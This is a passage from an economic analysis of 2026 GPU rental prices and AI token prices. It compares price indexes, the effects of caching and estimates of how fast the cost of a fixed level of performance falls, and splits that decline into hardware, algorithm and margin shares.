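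Indexes of actual transactions avoid some of these problems. Ornn builds its index from completed trades, according to *Investing in Ornn* by a16z crypto, an investor in the company. But even these indexes disagree. The transaction index that stood at $2.74 in mid-October had risen 4.6% in thirty days, which puts it at about $2.62 in mid-September. Ornn's H100 figure was $3.28 nine days earlier. CF Benchmarks, which publishes its own H100 index, notes that the market has no widely established reference price. S&P Global began publishing sixteen daily prices for four Nvidia chips on 1 December, according to *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026).

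### Rents in 2026

Rents fell in 2025, and many people expected them to keep falling. In theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, the founder of the index company Silicon Data recalled people asking why anyone needed a price index for something that would only get cheaper. By the time of the interview, neocloud rents for the A100, H100 and B200 had risen 15% to 20% since January.

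Ornn's index moved much further:

| 2026 | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | – | $2.03 | $2.31 |
| Early April | $1.77 | – | – |
| Late April | – | $3.15 | $4.95 |
| Mid-June | – | $3.47–3.78 | – |
| Early August | $2.69 | – | – |
| 7 September | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 |

The B200 figures for March and April come from the investor Tunguz, who also gives the gap between the B200 and the H200, from which the H200's rent can be calculated. The April figure for the H100 is the reference price of a bet on Ornn's index, listed in Octagon AI's *NVIDIA H100 SXM Compute Price Up or Down by Apr 10, 2026?* (2026). The June range comes from a forecast, FutureSearch's *January 2027: Monthly average compute price of NVIDIA's H200* (2026), and the August and September figures come from 정.

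The index is volatile, so growth rates calculated from two single days can mislead. The H100's rent rose 22% from early August to early September, but during that month it ranged from about $2.50 to over $3. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an anonymous guide to Silicon Data's indexes, describes a chart from late May on which Ornn's H100 index had jumped to about $3.20 and fallen back to $2.63, while Silicon Data's had climbed steadily to $2.64. The upward trend over the year is still clear, because the B200's rent nearly tripled in six months, a far larger change than these short-term swings.

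Tunguz links the jumps in B200 rents to the release of major AI models. Every major release since September 2025 came shortly before a jump or at the same time as one. The link is plausible, since a new model brings new users, but developers release models so often that almost any jump would fall close to a release.

Providers raised their posted rates too. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026) reports that the neocloud raised its no-contract rates for the H100, H200, B200 and B300 by 17% to 21% on 1 October. Its H100 rate had risen 53% since May, from $2.95 to $4.50 an hour, and its B300 rate had risen 56%, from $6.10 to $9.50. These rates apply to only a small part of Nebius's business, but its managers said they could already have sold all of their 2027 capacity on the terms of their latest contracts.

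The first clear declines came in November. SpaceX, which rents out chips from its data centres, cut the rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, according to a SemiAnalysis client note reported in 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. Small customers now pay about the same as large ones such as Anthropic and Google. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to other customers for early 2027 at about $5 an hour. The going rate for an H200 was $6.53, according to *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026). Parekh also reports that Ornn's index had fallen 24% for the B300 since mid-October, and 16% for the H200 and 9% for the B200 since early November.

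Other readings were mixed. In the week to 28 November, the B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85 and the B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% over November, the first monthly fall on record for most contract lengths, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that only clusters of up to about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper, and that large clusters with fast connections between the chips were still getting more expensive. SpaceX has an interest in that view because it rents out computing, though it was also trying to rent GB300s itself at the time.

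Even after these declines, rents were well above their level at the start of the year. An H200 rented for $6.53, more than three times its rent in early March.

### Why rents rose while chips improved

The break-even formula also gives a rough estimate of how much of the rent was due to scarcity. Temple 8 puts the price of a B200 at $40,000. If the rest of the server adds about a third, as it does for the H100, the hardware costs $54,000. With the same assumptions as before, and 2 kilowatts of power, the break-even rent is $2.08. Ornn's rent was $2.31 in early March and $6.75 in September, more than three times the break-even rent. Buildings, staff and networks could explain the September gap only if they cost over twice as much as the hardware and electricity. At the September rent, an owner who sold 80% of the hours would have earned back the $54,000 in about fourteen months.

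Owners could charge this much because nobody could add chips quickly. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, and only a few companies make it. They also need advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory and the processor on one base, and few factories can do that. The chips must then be housed in a building with enough electricity. 吳 reports that 451 Research, a consultancy owned by S&P Global, estimates that the GPU servers due to ship by the end of 2030 will require more than 60 gigawatts of additional data-centre capacity.

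Some of the increase reflects higher costs. Memory, networking and power equipment became more expensive, according to *Why Blackwell Didn’t Ease the H100 Market*, an article from a lender to chip owners. Temple 8 expected a B200 bought in late 2025 to cost more to replace a year later. But replacement costs would have had to triple to account for the rise in B200 rents.

Long contracts made the shortage worse for short-term renters. For most of 2026, the big AI laboratories and cloud companies took nearly all new chips on contracts of up to five years, because they could borrow more easily than others. According to 华尔街见闻, this left so few chips for leases under three years that trading in those leases almost stopped. Smaller companies competed for the remaining chips.

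The scarcity also raised the rents of older chips. A customer who can choose between a B200 and an H100 will pay for the H100 only in proportion to the work it does, which for 16-bit arithmetic is 44% of the B200's. If B200s rented at their break-even of $2.08 an hour, an H100 would be worth about $0.91, less than its own break-even rent. Better chips normally push down the rents of older ones in this way. In early 2025 SemiAnalysis called the rental market a buyers' market and quoted Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying that once Blackwell shipped in volume, "you couldn't even give Hoppers away", referring to the generation of the H100 and H200. But with the B200 at $6.75, an H100 was worth $2.97 by the same calculation. Its actual rent was higher still, probably because many customers could not get a B200 at all.

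Rents can also fall far below break-even. Once an owner has paid for a chip, renting it out at any price above the cost of electricity is better than leaving it idle. For the H100 in the example, electricity costs about 10 cents an hour. A surplus of chips could therefore push rents down as sharply as the shortage pushed them up.

### A shortage or the end of the trend

Computing became more expensive to rent in early 2026, after about two years of falling prices. The middle half of SemiAnalysis's contract rents for the H100 fell from $2.65–3.30 in late 2023 to $1.45–2.00 in December 2025. A shortage then pushed them back up to $2.10–2.70 by April 2026, roughly where they were in the second quarter of 2024.

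A more defensible claim is that the cost of supplying computing has fallen over periods of several years, and that rents have tended to follow it. Whether that still holds depends on whether prices in 2026 reflected a shortage or an end to technical progress. In a shortage, rents rise far above the owners' costs. If technical progress had stopped, new chips would cost as much per unit of speed as old ones, and rents would settle near that cost. Old chips would keep their value, but their rents would have no reason to double. The B200 rents for more than its break-even price, and rents for four-year-old chips have risen, which both point to a shortage.

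Prices for future delivery also help show whether customers expect a shortage to end. If they do, they will pay less for an hour next year than for an hour today. In April 2026 they did not. Silicon Data found that long contracts sometimes cost more than renting without one, because some companies were desperate to secure capacity (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By November, SpaceX was asking 23% less for H200s in early 2027 than the November rental price. But a supplier with 50,000 chips to rent out has to offer a discount anyway, which weakens the evidence that customers expected the shortage to end.

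The third sign is that prices fell in November, which SemiAnalysis attributes to new capacity, seeing no weakening of demand. Nvidia and its partners are adding over 600 megawatts, mostly for leases of one to three years. New US export rules also left owners looking for new tenants for about 300 megawatts that they had rented to customers abroad. Together, that is enough for about 450,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each. JPMorgan expected manufacturers to ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026, according to Parekh, and 23.3 million in 2027. The addition is small by comparison, but it went to the part of the market with the fewest chips to rent.

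Demand may also be softening. Brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to pass on to others the servers they had rented (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). If these start-ups had reserved more than they needed because they feared running short, the shortage itself caused part of the earlier demand.

Rents may still not return to the old trend. If demand keeps growing as fast as supply, they could stay high for years without any slowdown in chip technology. Memory is a more serious concern for the trend itself, because even before its price rose, it was improving much more slowly per dollar than arithmetic. The purchase price of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, will be a better test than any rental index. If Rubin chips cost as much per unit of speed as Blackwell chips even after memory becomes plentiful again, the trend has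 slowed.

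## Measuring the price per token

Most people who use AI pay for tokens, directly or through a subscription, rather than buying or renting chips. Estimates of how fast token prices fall vary much more than those for chips, from about 10% a year to a factor of 900. Much of the gap arises because researchers chose to measure different things.

### List prices and actual bills

Many developers charge one rate for input, another for output, and a third, much lower rate for cached input, which is text the model processed in an earlier request. According to YipitData, a market research company, caching cuts the cost of input by roughly 90%. A customer's average price per token can therefore fall a lot even if the listed prices stay the same.

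OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a list price of $5 per million tokens for fresh input, $30 for output and $0.50 for cached input, according to Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. Researchers often combine input and output into a single price by assuming three input tokens for every output token, which gives $11.25 for GPT-5.5. But the businesses that Ramp tracks paid an average of $1.42 in April 2026. Caching could explain almost all of the difference. If 85% of their tokens were cached input, 14% fresh input and 1% output, the average would be

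0.85 × $0.50 + 0.14 × $5 + 0.01 × $30 = $1.425

Which of two models looks cheaper can depend on which price is used. With the three-to-one blend, the older GPT-4o cost $4.38 in late 2024, according to data from Epoch AI, less than half the price of GPT-5.5. But in April 2026 Ramp's businesses paid $2.31 for GPT-4o, far more than they paid for GPT-5.5. They probably used the newer model more for agents, programs that work through a job in many steps and send the whole conversation back to the model at each step. Most of that input is cached, which lowers the average price.

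An index that leaves out the cached rate can miss a price cut. In September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 at the same input and output prices as Fable 5, $10 and $50, but lowered the cached rate from $1 to $0.25. Woolf estimates that this made the model 70% to 75% cheaper to use for coding, because cached input accounts for 96% to 99% of what coding agents spend on tokens. That estimate is probably too high. If 97% of the tokens are cached, 2% are fresh input and 1% are output, the bill falls by 44%. With the mix in the GPT-5.5 example, it falls by 23%.

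### Any model or a fixed level of performance

Statistical agencies usually measure the price of software by following the same product over time. This method misses most of the fall in AI prices, because developers have rarely changed the price of an existing model and instead launch a new one that is better or cheaper. In data up to November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found only one case of a developer changing the price of a proprietary model.

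Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models to measure how much the estimated price decline depends on the method. Over 2025 and 2026, the price of the same model fell at a log rate of 0.10 a year, or just under 10%. Zhu also estimated each model's capability from 4,605 benchmark results and found that the price of a given level of capability fell at a log rate of 0.73 a year, or 52%.

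Sorting models into price groups can hide how fast the price of a given quality falls. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds that prices halve every 1.1 years among the cheapest models and every 1.55 years in the middle group, with no clear trend among the most expensive, which cost more than $5 per million input tokens. But when the price of a given quality drops below $5, models of that quality move to a cheaper group, so the fall hardly shows in the most expensive one. The fitted lines also explain less than a third of the variation in price.

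Holding performance constant avoids this, but it makes the price index depend on benchmark scores. If a developer has trained a model on the test questions, the model's score overstates its ability, and that level of ability looks cheaper than it is. When Zhu removed the benchmarks flagged for such contamination, the ranking of the models hardly changed (the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.998), but the rate of price decline changed by 0.49 a year, two-thirds of the original estimate. The price index is more sensitive because it depends on how far apart the models are, not only on their order, to determine how much of a price difference reflects quality.

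### Cheaper tokens and more expensive tasks

Suppose an older model answers a question with 2,000 tokens at $10 per million, so the answer costs 2 cents. A newer model costs $2 per million tokens but uses 20,000, most of them for reasoning, so its answer costs 4 cents. The price of the answer doubled because the number of tokens grew by a factor of ten while the price per token fell by a factor of five. A task gets more expensive whenever the number of tokens grows by a larger factor than the price per token falls.

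Tasks now often use far more tokens than this. A typical agent job takes 96,000 tokens before the model answers, according to SemiAnalysis data cited by the journalist Derek Thompson. Even at $0.65 per million, those tokens cost about 6 cents, three times as much as the older model's answer in the example.

If a newer model uses extra tokens to solve a problem that the older one got wrong, the buyer has paid more for a better product. The price at fixed performance has risen only if the cheapest way to get an answer as good as the older model's has become more expensive.

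Zhu finds that the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased the number of tokens used per task faster than the price per token fell. This seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who find that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Both findings can be true if the cheapest suitable models became much cheaper to use while many other models produced increasingly long outputs. The two studies also cover different periods.

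### Estimates at fixed performance

A widely repeated early estimate is that AI gets ten times cheaper every year. It comes from *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), an article published by the venture capital firm a16z. Appenzeller tracked the price of the cheapest model that could score at least 42 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In November 2021, only GPT-3 could do it, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later, the small model Llama 3.2 3B could do it for $0.06. The price had fallen by a factor of 1,000, or a factor of ten per year.

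The price per token of models scoring 83 on the benchmark fell 62-fold in the 20 months after GPT-4 appeared, or about twelvefold a year. Appenzeller included only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and warned that developers could train on the test. His figure is a reasonable summary of those years, but it relies on a single benchmark and doesn't account for how many tokens an answer takes.

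In 2025, Epoch AI extended the approach to six benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, PhD-level science, programming, two levels of mathematics and head-to-head comparisons of chatbots. For each benchmark, it used the scores of well-known models as thresholds. It then found every model that set a new lowest price for reaching a threshold and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50.

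The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, the science test, fell by a factor of 40 a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By May 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored higher for $0.13, and in December Microsoft's Phi-4 did so for $0.12. Comparing only the first and last prices gives a factor of about 27 a year. The factor of 40 comes from a fitted line, which is steeper because it starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi-4's. Almost all of the fall came in the first fourteen months.

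The highest figures need more caution. The fastest decline in Epoch AI's data is in the price of matching GPT-4o on the science test, and it is based on four models released within seven months. In that time the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12, a factor of about 60. The figure of 900 comes from extending that rate to a full year. Epoch AI doubts that the fastest declines will last.

Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running a whole benchmark. They took token prices from Internet Archive copies of the website of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and tracks their prices. The copies date from April 2024 to November 2025. For each model they used the lowest price any provider offered and multiplied it by the number of tokens the model had used in Epoch AI's tests. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, a set of competition mathematics problems (AIME) and SWE-bench Verified,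 which consists of software engineering tasks. They then estimated this equation for each benchmark:

ln(*P*<sub>*it*</sub>) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × logit(*S*<sub>*i*</sub>) + β<sub>2</sub> × *t* + ε<sub>*it*</sub>

- *P*<sub>*it*</sub> is the cost in dollars of running the benchmark on model *i* at time *t*, measured in years.
- β<sub>0</sub> is a constant that sets the general level of prices.
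- *S*<sub>*i*</sub> is the model's score as a share of the maximum, and logit(*S*) = ln(*S* ÷ (1 − *S*)). This stretches the scale near the top, so that going from 90% to 99% counts for slightly more than going from 50% to 90%.
- β<sub>1</sub> measures how much more a higher score costs at a given date.
- β<sub>2</sub> measures how fast the cost changes each year for models with the same score.
- ε<sub>*it*</sub> is whatever the other terms leave unexplained, such as one company's unusually high prices.

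The log rate of decline is −β<sub>2</sub>. For GPQA Diamond it is 1.67, an annual factor of 5.3.

The main estimates cover only models on the price frontier, which are those for which no earlier model was both better and cheaper. The table shows the annual factors, with 90% intervals in brackets for the frontier estimates. Open-weight models are those whose developers publish the files, so anyone can run them.

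| Benchmark | Price frontier | Price frontier, open-weight only | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| AIME | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | – | 1.6 |

The range of 5 to 10 comes from rounding the first column. The interval for software engineering includes 1, so that result is compatible with no fall in price. That estimate uses only 13 observations, because few models had both a score and a price. Gundlach and colleagues left out cases where a model's price rose, usually because a cheap provider had stopped offering it. Leaving them out may make the decline look a little faster.

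How fast the price falls also depends on the level of performance. When Gundlach and colleagues split the GPQA Diamond results into bands by score, the price fell by a factor of 1.7 a year in the lowest band and 31 in the highest. Epoch AI found a similar pattern. Buyers who need only simple answers already pay very little and see the price fall slowly, while those who need results close to the current best can expect a steep fall soon after a model first achieves them.

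Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their estimates are so much lower than Epoch AI's. They count the tokens each model uses, leave out the first years of the market, and have almost ten times as many models for each benchmark.

The number of tokens used matters mostly for reasoning models, which Epoch AI excluded because their long outputs make the price per token misleading. For other models, Epoch AI compared six of its price trends with the cost of running the benchmark. In the trend where they differed most, the cost fell by a factor of 200 a year, while the price per token fell by a factor of 400.

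Leaving out the early years is a less convincing explanation. In Epoch AI's data, prices fell faster after January 2024, and excluding earlier models raises the median factor from 50 to 200. That fits Gundlach and colleagues' results only if the decline slowed sharply after February 2025, when Epoch AI's data end. The number of models probably matters more, because a line fitted to four or five prices can easily be too steep.

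A newer Epoch AI estimate lies between the two. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. He used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill.

| Source | Period | What became cheaper | Annual factor | Log rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | 2021–2024 | Cheapest token at a fixed MMLU score | 10 | 2.3 |
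| Epoch AI | 2021–early 2025 | Cheapest token at a fixed score, six benchmarks | 9–900 (median 50) | 2.2–6.8 (median 3.9) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024–November 2025 | Running a benchmark at a fixed score | 5–10 | 1.6–2.3 |
| Roodman | Since 2023 | A given level of performance, five benchmarks | 13 | 2.6 |
| Zhu | 2025–2026 | A token at constant capability | 2.1 | 0.73 |
| Zhu | 2025–2026 | A token from the same model | 1.1 | 0.10 |

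Zhu's quality-adjusted estimate is low partly because it covers the whole market. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates also drop when they include models off the price frontier, and the factor on GPQA Diamond is only 1.2 among all open-weight models. Some of those models may offer speed or other abilities that the benchmark doesn't measure, while others are overpriced.

For a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model, the best-supported estimate is that prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, because that estimate accounts for the number of tokens used and includes reasoning models. A company that has built its product around one model and can't easily switch can expect a rate closer to Zhu's lowest figure.

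### The rising cost of the newest models

The cost of using the best model available, by contrast, has risen. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running each record-setting model on their three benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. They had only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, so the range is rough, but the cost clearly rose.

Models became more expensive to run because they grew larger and reasoned for longer. Gundlach and colleagues give the example that if computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as much computation, the best answer costs ten times more. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

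Some of the progress on benchmarks came from spending more to run them. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running GPQA Diamond constant, scores on the price frontier improved about half as fast. Higher spending accounted for much less of the improvement in mathematics and software engineering.

The list price per token did not rise in the same way, and the increase in cost came mainly from the use of more tokens. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in 2021. In late 2024, OpenAI's leading model, o1, cost the same amount for output, as Appenzeller notes. In September 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both cost $50.

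Buyers willing to wait can avoid most of this cost. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 at $10 for input and $50 for output. On 29 September it released GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 and $10. Woolf tried both and found their performance comparable. If he is right, the price per token for that level of performance fell to a fifth in less than four weeks. A user who always moves to the newest and most capable model gets better results each time, but their bill may never fall.

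### What buyers paid in 2026

Several developers cut their list prices between July and September 2026. The table uses Woolf's figures, in dollars per million tokens. The last column shows the change in the average price for a customer whose tokens are 85% cached input, 14% fresh input and 1% output, as in the GPT-5.5 example.

| Change | Date | Input | Output | Cached input | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
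| GPT-5.6 Luna, price cut | 30 July | 1 → 0.20 | 6 → 1.20 | 0.10 → 0.02 | −80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, temporary price cut | 21 August | 5 → 4 | 30 → 20 | 0.50 → 0.40 | −23% |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 10 → 10 | 50 → 50 | 1 → 0.25 | −23% |
| Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 5 → 4 | 25 → 20 | 0.50 → 0.20 | −32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 4 → 2 | 20 → 10 | 0.40 → 0.10 | −58% |

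The price cuts to Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol made existing models cheaper, which had been rare until then. The other price changes came with a new version, so customers also got a better model. Phillips attributes the fall in prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

Two indexes show how these changes affected the average price. Ramp's index covers business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* tracks more than 300 models and weights their prices by usage. Silicon Data observes that usage partly through routing services, which pass customers' requests to many different models. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that by 22 October, Ramp's index was 48% below its late-February peak of $1.22 per million tokens, and Silicon Data's was 54% below its late-May peak of $2.07. Silicon Data's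 index then fell further, to $0.65 on 21 November. Woolf cites a similar figure from the software platform Vercel, whose customers' cost per token had dropped to 43% of its April level.

Measuring from a peak exaggerates how fast prices fall. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Silicon Data's index had doubled since late 2025. (Fortune described this as a doubling of spending, but the index measures the price per million tokens.) The index must therefore have been about $1 in late 2025, and by October it had returned to that level. At the May-to-October rate, prices would fall by a factor of almost seven in a year, but from late 2025 to late November 2026 they fell by a factor of about 1.5.

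Ramp's *The cost of AI is decreasing* (2025) reports that businesses paid $10 per million tokens in early 2024 and $2.50 in March 2025, a fourfold fall in a year. Ramp's later index gives a price of $1.15 for March 2026, a further fall by a factor of 2.2. These figures may not be fully comparable. Another Ramp page gives an average of $0.72 for April 2026, just one month after the $1.15 figure.

### Price cuts, cheaper models and cached tokens

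The average price paid per token can fall because sellers cut their prices, buyers switch to cheaper models, or more tokens are cached. Only a price cut makes the same purchase cheaper. A company that switches from a $10 model to a $2 model saves money, but it could have switched earlier, and it may get worse answers.

Buyers switched to cheaper models during the summer. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* shows that the share of tokens going to the most capable ("frontier") models fell from 53% in August to 45% in September. Some companies had made cheaper models the default for their employees.

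A shift of this size can't explain most of the fall in prices. If a frontier model costs five times as much per token as the others, a drop in the frontier share from 53% to 45% lowers the average price by 10%. Even if the other models were free, the average would fall by only 15%. Over roughly the same weeks, the average price fell 38% for OpenAI, to $0.48, and 22% for Anthropic, to $0.90, as Roytburg reports. The frontier share was also higher in September than at the start of July, so buyers moved slightly towards the expensive models over the summer.

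The evidence from October supports the same conclusion. Kharazian (2026), Ramp's lead economist, reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that the average price fell 21% in a month, while frontier models' share of spending rose from 67.7% to 69.5%. If a move to cheaper models had caused the fall, the frontier share should have dropped. But the frontier group includes both Fable, at $10 for input, and Sol, at $2, so a customer who switched from Fable to Sol would lower the average price without leaving the group.

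In September, Kharazian attributed the falling prices to both price cuts and cheaper models. In *Addressing myths on business AI spend*, Kharazian (2026) gives more weight to price cuts on both frontier and lightweight models. He points out that companies use frontier models more as they gain experience with AI. These models account for 25% of a company's AI spending after its first month of significant use and 64% by month 21. This makes a general shift to cheaper models less likely, but the figures compare companies at different stages and don't show what companies as a whole did in 2026.

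Silicon Data's head of research, Steve Hou, also points to price cuts by the big developers, but he attributes part of the decline to customers moving from frontier models to open ones. That move may be easier to see in Silicon Data's index than in Ramp's figures. Only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp's platform use open models, while Silicon Data gets some of its usage figures from routing services, where open models are popular.

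Cached tokens are harder to separate out. Chris Clark of OpenRouter, a routing service, told Phillips that the growing use of agents was lowering average prices because agents reuse so much of their input. In the GPT-5.5 example, if the cached share rises from 85% to 90% and fresh input falls from 14% to 9%, the average price drops 16%, from about $1.43 to $1.20, with no change in any list price. An agent that sends the same conversation fifty times uses far more tokens than a single question does, so its owner can pay less per token but more in total.

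## How much of the fall in token prices comes from chips

A rule that makes chips more expensive acts on only one part of the price of a token. The price of having a model do a task has three factors:

price of a task = cost per operation × operations per task × markup

The price of a token is the cost per operation, times the number of operations per token, times the seller's markup (its price divided by its cost). The cost per operation depends mainly on the hardware. The number of operations depends on the model and the software that runs it, which researchers group together as "algorithms". Because the three factors multiply, their logarithmic rates of change add up to that of the price, so each factor accounts for a definite share of any fall in price.

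### Hardware, algorithms and margins

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the three parts for April 2024 to November 2025. To remove changes in sellers' margins, they looked only at open-weight models, because competition between the companies that host them should keep prices close to the cost of running them. Prices for these models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on AIME. Removing the fall in hardware prices lowered those factors to 3.2 and 3.3, which leaves about a factor of 3 a year for algorithms.

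They estimated the effect of margins by dividing the price decline for closed-weight models by the decline for open-weight ones. Their tables don't list closed-weight models separately, so the calculation below uses the decline for all models on the price frontier instead.

| | GPQA Diamond: annual factor | Share of the fall | AIME: annual factor | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margins | 1.15 | 9% | 2.5 | 37% |
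| Hardware | 1.43 | 21% | 1.43 | 15% |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 70% | 3.3 | 48% |
| All three | 5.3 | 100% | 11.7 | 100% |

The benchmarks give similar estimates for algorithms but not for margins. A factor of 2.5 a year is probably too high for margins alone, because the ratio also includes any technical lead in mathematics that closed developers gained over the period. The algorithm estimates are close partly by luck, since their 90% intervals run from 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond and from 1.4 to 7.9 on AIME.

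"Algorithms" includes training small models to imitate large ones, storing parameters with fewer bits, and scheduling requests so that chips spend less time idle. It also includes mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Using all of them would take 18 times as much computing, though a conventional model of the same quality would probably need fewer than 671 billion.

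*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* also divides up the fall in cost, but it attributes −0.9% to hardware and 103.7% to a residual. The residual is whatever the measured inputs don't explain, so it can include shrinking margins as well as better software. The negative share for hardware is hard to reconcile with chips that offered more computing per dollar every year. The study's price history also has only 62 prices, compiled by hand. Gundlach and colleagues' split is more credible, but it depends on three assumptions.

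### Are open-weight prices close to cost?

Hosts' markup makes the estimate wrong only if the markup changes. If hosts always charged 50% more than their costs, their prices would fall at the same rate as those costs.

Margins may well have changed. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds a break in token prices in May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o and DeepSeek launched a model at $0.14 per million tokens. The date is rough, because only 16 of the prices come from before the break, but a price war at about that time would coincide with the start of Gundlach and colleagues' data. Hosts of open models had to compete with the new prices too. If they accepted lower margins, some of the factor of 3 comes from that and not from better algorithms.

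Prices also vary between hosts of the same model. In an earlier version of their work, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues note that the developer of an open model often charges much more for it than other hosts do. Hosts also charge more for faster responses, because a chip that answers each customer faster serves fewer customers at once. Using the cheapest host's price reduces the effect of both differences. When a reader questioned whether even that price was close to cost, Gundlach and colleagues agreed that many hosts still set their prices with fast responses in mind.

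Open models could also improve at a different pace from closed ones. Epoch AI put their lag at about a year in 2024, but its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a gap of about four months since January 2026. The two studies may measure the lag differently. If the lag did shrink, open models were catching up with closed ones as well as sharing in general progress, and their prices fell faster than the technical frontier advanced.

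### Which hardware trend applies?

Gundlach and colleagues took their hardware trend from Rahman, who found that performance per dollar improves by 30% a year. They mistakenly treated this as a 30% fall in price and multiplied by 0.7, which gives a hardware factor of 1.43 instead of 1.30. The error happens to bring their figure closer to more recent estimates.

The table repeats the calculation with other hardware trends. The last row uses Epoch AI's quarterly averages from the second quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, roughly the period of the token data, when buyers were switching to Blackwell chips.

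| Hardware trend | Annual factor | Algorithms (GPQA Diamond; AIME) | Hardware's share of the fall (GPQA Diamond; AIME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman, as published | 1.30 | 3.5; 3.6 | 16%; 11% |
| Rahman, as Gundlach and colleagues used it | 1.43 | 3.2; 3.3 | 21%; 15% |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | 1.49 | 3.1; 3.1 | 24%; 16% |
| Epoch AI, mid-2024 to end of 2025 | 1.78 | 2.6; 2.6 | 34%; 23% |

The 49% estimate therefore changes little. The last row makes more difference, but it probably overstates what hosts gained, because it describes the chips sold each quarter, while hosts also run chips they bought years earlier. SemiAnalysis's contract rents for the H100 give a lower figure, having fallen by a factor of about 1.3 a year between late 2023 and December 2025.

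In the earlier version of the study, Gundlach and colleagues avoided the hardware trend by comparing what hosts charged in mid-2025 for older and newer open models. All of these models ran on the hardware of the day, so better hardware couldn't explain the differences in price. The price of a given score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, fell by a factor of 3 to 12 for each year later that a model was released, depending on the method. This supports a factor of at least 3 a year for algorithms, although the comparison can't separate algorithms from differences in profit margins between old and new models.

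### Do the parts multiply independently?

Many gains need both better chips and better algorithms, but dividing out the hardware trend assumes that the two contribute separately. Fast 4-bit arithmetic on a chip saves nothing until someone prepares a model that works well at 4 bits, and such a model gains less speed on an older chip. For this reason, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* tests whole configurations, including the chip, the links between chips, the number format, the cache and the software that schedules requests.

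Peak speed also leaves out much of what a new chip offers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of peak speed could therefore serve about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before. Some of that gain presumably came from software, and some from faster memory and better connections in the new hardware. Gundlach and colleagues' method would attribute all of it to algorithms, so it probably understates the chips' share.

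Progress in algorithms also depends on chips because researchers need computing to find and test improvements. A rule that makes chips more expensive could therefore also slow the search for better algorithms.

With these reservations, chips seem to account for between a tenth and a third of the fall in token prices at fixed performance. Their share of a token's cost is a separate figure. An input can contribute little to a fall in price and still make up most of the cost, as rent can for a shop whose staff become more productive each year. How much a rule that changes chip prices would affect token prices depends on chips' share of the cost.

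### From the chip to the data centre

An H100 chip costs about $26,000, and a complete server costs about $35,000 per chip, so the chips make up roughly three-quarters of the server's price. The rest pays for ordinary processors, memory, cables and the case.

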